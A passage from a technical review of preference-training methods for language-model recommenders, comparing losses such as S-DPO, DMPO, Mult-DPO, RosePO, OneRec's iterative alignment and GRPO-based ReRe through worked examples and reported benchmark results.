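With three negatives, S-DPO needs the probabilities of four items, whereas three separate DPO pairs need six. The difference grows with the number of negatives. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same form of loss outside recommendation, to models that handle images as well as text.

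S-DPO is also closer to next-token training than its origin suggests. Suppose the reference model is uniform, beta is 1, the negatives are all the other items in the catalogue, and the model assigns no probability to invented titles. The weights are then proportional to the items' probabilities, and the S-DPO loss is −log p(A), exactly the next-token loss for the item. S-DPO adds a choice of negatives, a reference model for measuring change, and a setting, beta, for how much change to allow.

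The S-DPO gradient raises log p(A) with a weight of one minus A's share, here 0.389. It lowers the log-probabilities of the negatives with the same total weight, split in proportion to their w, so B gets 0.267 and C gets 0.122. Chen, Tan and colleagues describe this as an automatic focus on hard negatives, those with a relatively high implicit reward, which they say the recommender is more likely to choose.

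But a high implicit reward does not guarantee a high rank. At the first training step every ratio is 1, so B, with a probability of 0.40, and C, with 0.05, are pushed down equally. Later, an item that had risen from 0.001 to 0.003 would be pushed down more than three times as hard as B, although almost no user would ever see it. The weight favours negatives whose probability has risen relative to the reference model. Those are worth correcting, but they may not be the items ranked above A.

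### What beta does

Beta determines how much evidence it takes to overturn the reference model's order. Suppose that a share α of users with this history would prefer A to B. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that a perfectly trained DPO model satisfies

p(A)/p(B) = q(A)/q(B) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

If 80% of users prefer A to B, then α/(1 − α) is 4. If the reference model makes B four times as probable as A, perfect training with beta at 1 makes them equally probable. With beta at 0.5, A becomes four times as probable as B, but with beta at 5 it reaches only a third of B's probability. A high beta can therefore leave B ranked first even though most users prefer A.

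Engineers can rarely estimate α from recommendation logs, because most histories occur only once. In this example, the log contains a single preference for A. If the engineer treats it as certain, the formula has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. The result then depends on how soon the gradient fades and when the engineer stops training. The sigmoid factor in the gradient starts at 0.5. By the time the model scores A as high as B, the factor is still 0.47 if beta is 0.1, but it is 0.2 if beta is 1 and below 0.001 if beta is 5, so a high beta nearly stops training on this pair before its order changes.

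Loss values from runs with different betas are not comparable. When A and B are equally likely, the same probabilities give a loss of 0.626 if beta is 0.1 and 0.001 if beta is 5.

Chen, Tan and colleagues tested S-DPO on LastFM, a music dataset, using three negatives per example and beta values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Low values reduced the hit rate and the share of valid answers. They attribute this to preference training overwhelming what the model had learned from next-token training. A very high value prevented the model from learning the ranking. They used a beta of 1 for their main experiments.

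That choice is a poor default for other systems. In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer language models of two sizes and again found that very low and very high values of beta did badly. The best beta was consistently lower for films and books than for Reddit conversations in which people ask for recommendations. They suggest that a language model starts out stronger on conversations because it can understand the request, while recommending from a list of films depends more on patterns of who watched what. A higher beta keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, which is more useful when the reference model is already strong.

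Zhu and colleagues chose beta by ranking 200 sampled candidates, then tested on the full catalogue. Krichene and Rendle showed that sampling can change which model scores best, so the chosen beta may not have been the best for the final test.

A single beta also treats every negative alike. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each negative its own beta. They lower it when the negative's probability is close to the preferred item's and well above the easy negatives', so that the model can move further on that comparison. They raise it when the model already separates the two items clearly. Their formula uses the model's current probabilities, which determine the served ranking, rather than the implicit rewards.

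### Averaging the negatives

*Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed direct multi-preference optimisation (DMPO) in the same year as S-DPO, but DMPO handles several negatives differently. It subtracts the negatives' average implicit reward from the preferred item's and applies the DPO formula to the result. Bai and colleagues used items rated three stars or fewer as negatives, so their data contained real dislikes as well as preferences.

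In the example, B and C have an average implicit reward of −0.525, and the DMPO loss is 0.259. DMPO pushes both negatives down equally, whatever their probabilities, so its loss can fall when an easy negative becomes less likely even if a difficult one becomes more likely. If further training cuts C to 0.001, raises B to 0.52 and leaves A at 0.20, the DMPO loss falls to 0.078, although B's lead over A has more than doubled. S-DPO's loss rises slightly, from 0.493 to 0.507, because it adds the weights themselves and C's weight cannot fall below zero.

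Hu and colleagues saw something similar in real training, where the share of negatives at least as probable as the preferred item rose from 6.3% to 7.6% as the DMPO loss fell. They argue that next-token training has already separated most negatives from the preferred item, so these easy cases dominate both the average and the gradient. They instead train on the negatives that the model currently ranks too high or nearly too high. In the example, this would keep B and ignore C.

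### Several preferred items

S-DPO and DMPO allow only one preferred item per example, although a user may have liked several. Plackett–Luce can also describe this case, where every liked item should rank above every negative but the liked items can be in any order. The calculation must then add up the probabilities of all possible orders of the liked items, and ten items have 3.6 million orders. Even in a more efficient form of the sum, the number of terms doubles with each additional liked item.

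Mult-DPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, replaces the exact probability with an easier one. It imagines drawing k items with replacement, where k is the number of liked items and each draw picks an item in proportion to its weight w. It then asks how likely the draws are to contain every liked item exactly once. If W is the total weight of all the candidates, the loss is

L_Mult-DPO = −log(k!) − Σ log(w_i/W),

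with the sum running over the liked items. With one liked item, this is S-DPO.

With two liked items, one negative and equal weights, the exact probability that both liked items outrank the negative is 1/3. Mult-DPO's substitute is 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.222. With eight negatives, the values are much closer: the exact probability is 0.0222 and the substitute is 0.0200. Zhu and colleagues prove that the substitute never exceeds the exact probability, so Mult-DPO's loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. They also prove that the possible gap shrinks as the negatives' total weight grows relative to the liked items'.

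The substitute makes the liked items compete with one another, because each w_i is divided by a total that includes the other liked items. The gradient pushes down any liked item whose share of W exceeds 1/k, even if the negatives have almost no weight left. The loss is lowest when all the liked items have gained equally on the reference model, although nothing in the data justifies that. The exact Plackett–Luce loss can approach zero without equalising those gains.

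Zhu and colleagues compared the losses on the full catalogue, using a language model with three billion parameters. These are their NDCG@5 scores:

| Training | Goodreads (books) | MovieLens-10M | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only (BigRec) | 0.1109 | 0.0747 | 0.1228 |
| DPO | 0.0870 | 0.0559 | 0.0915 |
| DMPO | 0.0932 | 0.0562 | 0.0981 |
| S-DPO | 0.1181 | 0.0631 | 0.1043 |
| All liked–negative pairs | 0.1252 | 0.0672 | 0.1147 |
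| Mult-DPO | 0.1288 | 0.0751 | 0.1369 |

Using more of the available comparisons raised scores at every step, but plain DPO and DMPO scored below next-token training on all three datasets, and S-DPO did so on two. Given standard errors between 0.0020 and 0.0035, Mult-DPO's lead over next-token training is clear on Goodreads and Reddit but not on MovieLens, where it appears only further down the ranked list. On Goodreads, the D3 decoder of Bao and colleagues reached 0.1254 without any preference training. Mult-DPO's designers also ran this evaluation themselves, on data chosen to contain several liked items per example.

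The method also extends to graded preferences. Five-star films must outrank all lower-rated films, four-star films must outrank all films rated below four, and so on, with one Mult-DPO loss for each boundary. On MovieLens, with a smaller model, this raised NDCG@5 from 0.0650 to 0.0732.

### Weighting comparisons by their place in the list

None of these losses takes account of position, yet an error at the top of a list costs more than one further down. *LiPO* (2024), whose title stands for listwise preference optimisation, brings in an older idea from web search. Its main version, LiPO-λ, applies the DPO loss to every pair of items and multiplies each pair by

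|G_i − G_j| × |1/D_i − 1/D_j|.

Here G is an item's value, such as 1 if the user took it and 0 otherwise. D is the discount for its rank, which is log₂(rank + 1) in NDCG. The product is the change in DCG if the two items swapped places. The table's row for all liked–negative pairs is a simpler version without these weights.

LiPO-λ takes its ranks from the implicit rewards, which put A first, B second and C third. Swapping A with B would lower NDCG by 0.369 and swapping A with C would lower it by 0.5, so the pair with C receives more weight. In the ranking that users see, B is first and A second. Using those ranks would give the pair with B a weight of 0.369 and the pair with C only 0.131, so training would concentrate on B, the item ahead of A. A loss that includes NDCG can therefore optimise it for a different ranking from the one users see.

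Advertising systems have adopted the idea because ads differ in value. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) introduces RSPO (ranking-guided softmax preference optimisation), which combines LiPO's kind of weighting with S-DPO and is used in a live system, GR4AD. RSPO aims to reduce Σ G_i − Σ G_i/D_i, the value lost because items are not all in first place. If only A has value and it ranks second, the lost value is 0.369. GR4AD continues supervised training on logged behaviour alongside RSPO. It gives the supervised part more weight when the model's ranking is far from the ranking by reward, and shifts weight towards RSPO as the two rankings become more similar.

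Its successor, GR4AD-X, extends the value signal to each partial identifier, so the model learns which opening codes lead to valuable ads. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports a series of live tests in which this change raised the revenue gain over GR4AD from 2.00% to 2.28%. The previous step, scaling up the model, had added 1.42 percentage points. GR4AD already used RSPO, so the extra 0.28 points measure only the refinement, not the whole contribution of preference training.

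Other recent work compares entire lists and leaves out the reference model. In *ReAlign* (2026), Yan and Li collect a pool of possible lists for each user and sort them with a reward model. They then train the recommender to make each list more probable than all those ranked below it. The loss uses the lists' own probabilities, so it cannot reward a list merely for becoming more probable than it was under a reference model. On KuaiRand, a set of short-video logs, NDCG rose from 0.8305 after supervised training to 0.8530 with this ranking loss, and to 0.8551 when they added a second loss that matches the spread of the reward scores. Without a reference model, however, the recommender's order depends more on the reward model's scores.

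## Choosing the preferred and rejected items

A preference loss needs both a preferred and a rejected output, but a recommender's log usually supplies only the preferred one. An engineer has to choose the rejected one, which could be anything from a random item in the catalogue to a list that a reward model scored badly. This choice changes what the model learns, even if the loss stays the same.

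### What a set of pairs teaches

Suppose many users share the same history and the engineer builds one pair from each. Let pos(i) be the share of preferred items that are item i, neg(i) the share of rejected items that are i, and ref(i) the reference model's probability for i. If the engineer draws the two sides independently, pairs in which A beats B occur with frequency pos(A) × neg(B), and pairs in which B beats A with frequency pos(B) × neg(A). In the previous section's formula for a perfectly trained model, α/(1 − α) stood for the odds that users prefer A to B. Here those odds are the ratio of the two frequencies, pos(A) neg(B) / (pos(B) neg(A)). Applying the formula to every pair of items gives the ideal result

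new(i) ∝ ref(i) × (pos(i)/neg(i))^(1/β),

where new(i) is the trained model's probability for item i.

S-DPO has the same ideal result if the engineer draws all its negatives independently from neg.

Take three items, A, B and C, that users with this history took 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Suppose next-token training worked perfectly, so the reference model gives them the same probabilities, and beta is 1. The source of the negatives then decides the outcome:

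| Source of negatives | neg for A, B, C | Ideal result for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |
| Popular items | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.37, 0.27, 0.36 |
| The reference model's outputs | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

Random negatives keep the items in the same order and make the model more confident in it. Popular negatives move C from third place to second. Users with this history take C twice as often as users in general (20% against 10%), and pos/neg is the ratio of these two rates, so the model learns what is distinctive about these users. Negatives from the reference model change nothing here, because pos and neg are equal.

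With popular negatives, lowering beta to 0.5 would give (0.24, 0.21, 0.55) and put C first, while raising it to 5 would give (0.48, 0.30, 0.23) and keep the original order.

Real training only roughly follows this formula, so the formula is best used to predict the direction of a change. Most histories occur once, so the model has to infer the shares from similar histories. An item that never appears on the preferred side has an ideal probability of zero, and one that appears only there has an infinite ratio. Both cases are common when there are thousands of items and only a few negatives per example. Training also stops long before it reaches the ideal probabilities, and the probabilities of items that share tokens rise and fall together. No reference model matches the log exactly, which is one reason random negatives can help. They combine the reference model's ranking with the log's.

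### Random, popular and similar items

A random item is the easiest negative to obtain and is seldom a false negative. If a user would enjoy 100 of 10,000 books, a random book is a false negative 1% of the time. But the model usually learns little from a random item, because next-token training has already put most of the catalogue far below the item the user took.

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RosePO*, compared random negatives with three alternatives. They started with a language model of eight billion parameters that had already had next-token training, and tested how often it ranked the held-out item above 20 random others. These are the HR@1 scores, averaged over five runs:

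| Rejected item | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-token training only) | 0.4674 | 0.5165 | 0.5105 |
| Random | 0.4632 | 0.5285 | 0.5283 |
| Similar to the history | 0.4400 | 0.5314 | 0.5121 |
| Popular | 0.4758 | 0.5328 | 0.5261 |
| One of the model's own errors | 0.5053 | 0.5398 | 0.5322 |

The similar item is the one whose text most resembles the user's history. Liao and colleagues included it because language models can rely too much on surface resemblance, for example by recommending *Waterloo Bridge* to someone who watched *The Bridges of Madison County*. But resemblance is often a good guide, and penalising it lowered HR@1 on MovieLens by 0.027. The model trained on similar negatives did, however, do better than the next-token model in a harder test, where the other candidates also resembled the history.

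Popular negatives did about as well as random ones and shifted recommendations towards less popular items, as the formula predicts. Liao and colleagues measure popularity bias as the log-popularity of a recommendation minus the average for the user's history. When they picked one of the three non-random sources for each pair, this bias fell from 0.246 to 0.174 on Steam, and HR@1 rose to 0.5261. On Goodreads, the bias went from −0.258 to −0.330. They count this as an improvement too, although the model was already recommending less popular books than its users had read.

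### Items the user skipped or disliked

An item that the user saw and passed over is better evidence of dislike than one the user never saw. Using such items as the rejected ones also removes the effect of exposure from the ideal result, because exposure scales clicks and skips equally and so cancels in their ratio. In the earlier example of two films, 2.5% of all users click on the first film, which the platform showed widely, and 47.5% skip it, a ratio of 0.053. For the second, 1.2% click and 0.8% skip, a ratio of 1.5.

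If the reference model matches the log and beta is 1, training on skipped negatives makes the second film about 14 times as probable as the first. With random negatives, the first film's lead would grow from about 2:1 to more than 4:1. But the cancellation holds only for people who were shown each film. If the platform showed the second film mainly to the people most likely to enjoy it, the log contains no evidence about how anyone else would respond.

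The engineer also needs to know what the user saw, because an app may deliver ten items to someone who looks at three. Yan and Li's ReAlign treats browsing as a series of chances to leave. If h(j) is the probability of leaving at position j, the user reaches position t with probability (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)). With a 20% chance of leaving at each position, only 21% of users reach the eighth item, so at most about one in five unclicked items at that position was seen and skipped.

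Yan and Li have to infer the exit point from behaviour. In their short-video data, it is the position after which every play time falls below a threshold. In their advertising data, it is the last click, so any ad the user saw and ignored after that point counts as unseen. They use these estimates to train a reward model, but an engineer could also use them to give less weight to unclicked items far down a list.

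Explicit dislikes remove the need to guess whether the user saw an item, but they are scarce and mostly concern items the user chose to try. Someone who watches a film and rates it low was attracted to it but disappointed, so the rating can teach the model about satisfaction, which clicks measure poorly. Bai and colleagues used low ratings as negatives in DMPO, but Liao and colleagues removed ratings below three stars from MovieLens and below five from Goodreads before building any pairs. Their comparison therefore leaves out the least ambiguous negatives in the data, as well as skipped items.

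### The model's own errors

The most successful negatives in the comparison came from the model's own rankings. For each training example, Liao and colleagues randomly picked one of the candidates that the next-token model had ranked above the item the user took. If the model had ranked that item first, they used a random negative. These pairs concentrate training on the mistakes that lower HR@1.

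The lead over random negatives was 0.042 on MovieLens, 0.011 on Goodreads and only 0.004 on Steam. Training and testing also both involved choosing from a short list in the prompt, so the result is less informative about a recommender that must search a whole catalogue.

SPRec, another recent method, repeatedly trains the model against its own outputs, a procedure known as self-play. The ideal formula helps to explain why this might reduce bias. When the engineer samples negatives from the reference model, neg equals ref, and the result is proportional to

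ref(i)^(1 − 1/β) × pos(i)^(1/β).

With a beta of 1, this is pos, the frequencies in the log. Suppose users took A, B and C with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Self-play, which trains the model against its own outputs, would restore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Random negatives would make the model even more overconfident, at 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. With a beta of 2, self-play would only partly correct the model, to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.14.

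Self-play can therefore correct a model that recommends popular items even more often than users choose them. With a beta of 1, self-play trains the model to match the log, as next-token training does, so any exposure bias in the log remains.

### How many negatives to use

Extra negatives give the model more comparisons per example, but Hu and colleagues found that they can also make it worse. On LastFM, they used up to 19 negatives per example and tested how often the model ranked the held-out item above 20 others. MPPO is another loss that accepts several negatives, and DynamicPO is their own remedy:

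| Loss | Best HR@1 (negatives used) | HR@1 with 19 negatives | With 19 negatives and DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.6332 (3) | 0.5936 | 0.6854 |
| MPPO | 0.6922 (5) | 0.6649 | 0.7010 |
| S-DPO | 0.6754 (19) | 0.6754 | 0.6842 |

DMPO's accuracy dropped sharply beyond three negatives, even though its training loss kept falling. S-DPO's accuracy rose steadily from 0.6389 with one negative and was still improving at 19, so the number of negatives alone cannot explain DMPO's decline.

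Hu and colleagues attribute it to the easy negatives, which dominate DMPO's average. Early in training, only 6.3% of negatives, or about one in 15, were at least as probable as the preferred item. With 15 negatives per example, DMPO gives the one that needs correcting only a fifteenth of the weight. S-DPO probably avoids this because it gives a negative less weight as that negative's implicit reward falls.

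DynamicPO reselects the negatives at each training step. If any are more probable than the preferred item, it trains only on those. Otherwise it groups the negatives into three clusters by log-probability and keeps the most probable cluster. On average, 3.4 negatives remain, and DynamicPO sets beta separately for each.

With 15 negatives, adding DynamicPO to DMPO raised HR@1 from 0.5848 to 0.6661 on LastFM, from 0.5349 to 0.6728 on Goodreads and from 0.6383 to 0.6990 on Steam. Training took less than 1% longer. On LastFM, nearly all the gain came from the selection. It reached 0.6593 alone, compared with only 0.5884 for the changing beta alone.

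An engineer could get much of this benefit by simply keeping the three most probable negatives, which gave 0.6492 on LastFM and 0.6645 on Goodreads. S-DPO already gives more weight to some negatives than others. Adding DynamicPO to it with 15 negatives gained only about 0.005 on each dataset, so anyone using S-DPO has much less reason to adopt DynamicPO.

### False negatives

Selecting the most probable negatives also increases the risk of choosing false negatives, which are items the user would have liked. When the model ranks an item above the one the user chose, the model may be wrong, or the user may never have seen the item. DynamicPO trains the model to rank the item lower in either case. Offline tests cannot reveal this problem because they also count every item except the held-out one as wrong.

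Liao and colleagues address it by treating each preference as uncertain. Let Δ be the preferred item's implicit reward minus the rejected item's, and let ε be the estimated probability that the user would actually prefer the rejected item. Their loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

In plain DPO, ε is zero and the loss keeps falling as the gap Δ grows. With a positive ε, the loss is lowest at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε). For example, if ε is 0.3, the loss falls until Δ reaches about 0.85, then rises.

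RosePO estimates ε separately for each user and pair, using scores from SASRec. If s₁ is the score of the preferred item and s₂ that of the rejected one, then

ε = exp(s₂) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Substituting this into the expression for the best gap gives Δ = s₁ − s₂, so the smoothed loss trains the language model to reproduce SASRec's score differences. This can shrink the learned gap between two items that both suit the user. But the target also includes SASRec's mistakes, and SASRec was trained on a log with the same exposure problem. Liao and colleagues describe the scores as predicted probabilities. If so, Δ cannot exceed 1 and ε cannot fall below 0.27, even when the preference is obvious.

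Their comparison of losses suggests that noisy pairs do real harm. These are again HR@1 scores:

| Training | MovieLens | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 0.4674 | 0.5165 | 0.5105 |
| Plain DPO | 0.4484 | 0.5092 | 0.4669 |
| DPO with the same ε for every pair | 0.4821 | 0.5131 | 0.4744 |
| DPO plus a next-token term (RPO) | 0.5011 | 0.5344 | 0.5293 |
| RosePO | 0.5053 | 0.5398 | 0.5322 |

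Next-token training beat plain DPO on all three datasets, and RosePO beat next-token training on all three. But RPO, which continues to train on the preferred item's tokens alongside DPO, came within 0.006 of RosePO on every dataset without estimating uncertainty. RPO is the easier method to try first, and it doesn't require a second recommender.

### Correlations that do not last

A model can also learn misleading associations from accurate pairs. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, demand for medical supplies and fitness products rose together, so a model trained on that period may still associate the two long after the lockdowns ended. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a confounder, an outside condition that influences both users' histories and their choices.

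They argue that if such a condition is associated more with preferred items than with rejected ones, DPO gives it increasing weight as training continues. This happened with popularity in their experiments. After DPO, the model recommended more items from the two most popular of five groups and fewer from the two least popular. The ideal formula gives the same result for random negatives, because it multiplies the reference model's skew towards popular items by the skew in the log.

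CausalDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss. It clusters the examples in each batch by the language model's internal representations and gives each example a probability of belonging to each cluster. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's outputs for different clusters, so training favours patterns that hold in all of them. Nobody has to label the conditions in advance. On the Yelp data the clusters roughly followed popularity, and on MovieLens they followed the time period.

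Zhao and colleagues tested the method on data that differed from the training data in popularity, time period or exposure. The table gives HR@10 as a percentage, with the whole catalogue as candidates:

| Training | Yelp (popularity) | MovieLens-10M (time) | Book-Crossing (exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only (BigRec) | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DMPO | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| S-DPO | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
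| RosePO | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| SPRec | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| CausalDPO | 1.53 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Book-Crossing, all four older preference methods did worse than next-token training. SPRec was the best of the four on Yelp, which fits its aim of reducing bias, but it had no such advantage on Book-Crossing. An engineer who expects conditions to change should therefore test on a later period or a different exposure policy before adopting any of these methods.

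CausalDPO had the highest score on each dataset, though even at its best it ranked the hidden item in the top ten for only about 15 users in a thousand. Each epoch took about 20% longer than with DPO. The penalty also cannot distinguish a temporary condition from a lasting difference in taste. If one cluster is mostly children and another is mostly horror fans, the penalty should not push their recommendations together.

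### Pairs from a reward model

At Kuaishou, each preference pair consists of two lists of videos. The log contains no natural pairs, because the platform shows a user one list when they open the app and cannot show the same person a different list at the same moment to see which works better. Deng and colleagues therefore generate both lists with OneRec and use a reward model to choose between them.

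The reward model takes a user and a batch of videos. It first relates each video to the user's past behaviour, then uses attention to relate the videos to one another, because a video's value can depend on what else is in the batch. It then predicts session watch time and the probabilities that the user will view, follow and like. Deng and colleagues train it on logged sessions and their actual outcomes.

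OneRec itself begins with next-token training on high-quality sessions, written as five videos with three codes each. After that, Deng and colleagues add what they call iterative preference alignment. For a random 1% of the training examples, the procedure is as follows:

1. The current model generates 128 different batches with beam search.
2. The reward model scores each batch.
3. The batch with the highest score becomes the preferred output, and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected output.
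4. The training system adds the DPO loss on this pair to the usual next-token loss.

The other 99% of examples use only the next-token loss. After each round, the updated model generates the next set of batches and becomes the new reference model.

The preferred output no longer has to be something a user took, so OneRec can learn to produce batches that nobody has seen. Training is no longer limited by the old system's choices, but it now depends on the reward model's scores for unfamiliar batches. A fixed reward model also always ranks the same two batches the same way, so, as with a single logged preference, there is no finite ideal gap between them.

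Replacing the reference model each round further weakens the effect of beta, which then penalises only the change since the previous round. Under the ideal formula, five rounds with the same preferences and a beta of 1 would move the model as far as one round with a beta of 0.2.

Deng and colleagues varied the share of examples with a DPO loss from 1% to 5%. A 5% share required five times as much computation to generate the batches but brought little improvement. On average, a 1% share achieved 95% of the best performance they observed.

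OneRec's main offline comparison reports the reward model's predictions. After preference training, the mean score for session watch time rose from 0.0991 to 0.1025, and the maximum rose from 0.1529 to 0.1933. For likes, the mean rose from 0.0360 to 0.0397 and the maximum from 0.0660 to 0.1203. OneRec's gains over other forms of DPO were also mostly in the maximum. S-DPO's mean for watch time was 0.1021, almost the same as OneRec's. Since the same reward model chose the training pairs, these figures show that OneRec learned to raise the reward, but they are not independent evidence that users preferred the videos.

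The live test is much better evidence. Deng and colleagues used 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic to compare OneRec with the existing multi-stage recommender:

| System | Total watch time | Average view duration |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec, 0.1 billion parameters | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| OneRec, 1 billion parameters | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| OneRec, 1 billion parameters, with preference training | +1.68% | +6.56% |

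The paper's headline gain of 1.6% in watch time therefore comes from replacing the whole recommender. Preference training added 0.47 percentage points, a little over a quarter of the total, while the larger model added 0.64. For a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, 0.47 points is a worthwhile gain from pairs built on 1% of the training examples. But the paper gives no margins of error, so the precision of that estimate is hard to judge.

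Deng and colleagues also report limited live results for interactions such as likes. Offline, the maximum predicted score for likes had risen by 82%, more than for any other outcome. This mismatch is a good reason not to substitute a predicted reward for a live test.

*Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same best-and-worst selection to text. A language model writes ten descriptions of a user's tastes, and a conventional recommender uses each one to re-rank items. The description with the highest NDCG becomes the preferred output, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected output. NDCG measures how well the ranking matches recorded preferences, so scoring doesn't require a prediction about a list that nobody has seen. With one re-ranking model on MovieLens, NDCG@5 was 0.7756 without generated text, 0.7817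 with an earlier text-based method and 0.7853 with this one.

Yan and Li's ReAlign partly supports OneRec's approach. It also trains a generator with a reward model's scores, but it only reorders a small set of candidates, and it learns from every list in the pool instead of just the best and worst. The pool combines lists that users saw, the generator's own samples and lists from other re-ranking methods. Yan and Li include lists from outside the generator so that training doesn't just reinforce the kinds of lists it already produces.

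On KuaiRand, reward-guided training without the supervised stage reached an NDCG of 0.8369, against 0.8551 for the full method. NDCG here measures agreement with users' recorded engagement, so the full method's gain over supervised training isn't only a higher score from the reward model. The result is offline, though, and doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the best and worst lists.

The reward model's design mattered more than the details of the preference loss. The model scores a list by multiplying each item's value by the probability that the user reaches its position, then adding up the results. When Yan and Li used the same probability for every position instead, NDCG fell from 0.8551 to 0.8341. None of their changes to the preference loss lowered NDCG by more than 0.0024.

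## On-policy reinforcement learning, and how the methods compare

DPO usually trains on pairs prepared in advance. OneRec refreshes its pairs after each round, but they stay fixed during a round while the model changes. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates new recommendations at every training step and learns from the rewards they earn. Items the current model wrongly favours therefore become negative examples straight away, and items it has learned to avoid stop appearing.

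A common algorithm for on-policy reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and it has worked well for mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer. Tan and colleagues adapted GRPO to recommendation in a method called ReRe, which checks whether the model generated the item the user chose next.

### One training step

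For each user's history, ReRe goes through four steps:

1. The current model generates a group of 16 different items with constrained beam search and ranks them by probability.
2. The item that the user took gets a reward of 1. Every other item gets a penalty, which is larger the higher the model ranked it.
3. The training system subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each item's advantage.
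4. The update raises the log-probability of items with a positive advantage and lowers it for items with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

To set the penalties, ReRe gives a wrong item at rank ρ a weight of 1/log₂(ρ + 1), the same discount as in NDCG. It then divides each weight by the total for all the wrong items, so the penalties add up to −1. Take a group of only four items in which the model ranks the right one second. The wrong items have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.43, which makes their penalties −0.52, −0.26 and −0.22. The mean reward is then zero and the standard deviation is 0.59:

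| Rank | Item | Reward for exact match only | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.88 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.38 |

With the penalty, the item ranked above the correct one is pushed down twice as hard as the item just below the correct one. These ranks come from the model's own probabilities, so they match the order users would see, unlike DPO's implicit rewards.

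GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and it subtracts from its objective beta times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. It therefore directly optimises average reward minus a KL penalty, the objective from which DPO was derived. Tan and colleagues set beta at only 0.001 and let the reference model follow the trained one, so the penalty was weak. Smaller betas generally worked better in their tests, up to a point.

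### How the exact-match reward differs from next-token training

If the model samples items at random from its own probabilities, its average exact-match reward for a user is p, the probability of the item the user took. Reinforcement learning therefore raises p, while next-token training raises log p. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so under reinforcement learning an item with a probability of 0.1 gets 100 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.001, whereas next-token training weights them equally. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, reduces the ratio to about ten. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly refines recommendations that the model already has nearly right.

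Next-token training and reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward also have different optima. In the earlier example, users with the same history chose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The next-token loss is lowest when the model matches those shares, but the average exact-match reward is highest when it always recommends A. A weak KL penalty does little to prevent this.

Tan and colleagues' training observations are consistent with that. When they drew the 16 items by ordinary random sampling, the number of different items in a group fell sharply during training, which left fewer negatives to learn from. Beam search avoids duplicates, but it counts each of the 16 items once regardless of its probability, so the weights above hold only approximately.

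The sampling method had a large effect. On Amazon's industrial products, NDCG@10 was 0.1044 with ordinary sampling, 0.1122 with 24 items generated and a varied 16 kept, and 0.1220 with beam search. Adding the rank penalty to beam search raised the score only to 0.1256. Larger groups also helped, up to 32, the largest size tested.

### Groups that miss the right item

If none of the 16 items is the right one, every exact-match reward is zero, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that user. *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this could happen, using models that had finished next-token training on semantic IDs. In 52.5% to 63.9% of test cases from two Amazon datasets, depending on the dataset and model size, none of the model's first 16 candidates had even the right first code.

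ReRe's penalty has a different problem in such groups, because the published formula applies even when the right item is absent. With four wrong items, it produces advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.95, so the update makes the fourth item more probable although nothing suggests that the user wants it. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source system that combines semantic IDs, next-token training and GRPO, has a similar penalty. According to Yu and colleagues, it applies only when the group contains the right item.

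Their own method, DASO, partly addresses this. Suppose an ID has three codes, and eight of the 16 generated items have the right first code but none has the right second code. DASO replaces the eight items that match least. It gives the model the correct first code for four of the replacements and the correct first two codes for the other four, and the model generates the rest. DASO also rewards each item for the share of its codes that match from the start, which is 1/3 if only the first code matches.

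This brings reinforcement learning closer to next-token training, because the log now provides some of the codes. GRPO updates only the codes the model generated itself, but DASO adds a small next-token loss on the full ID. Without that loss, HR@5 fell in all four combinations of dataset and model size, for example from 0.1639 to 0.159 on office products with the smaller model.

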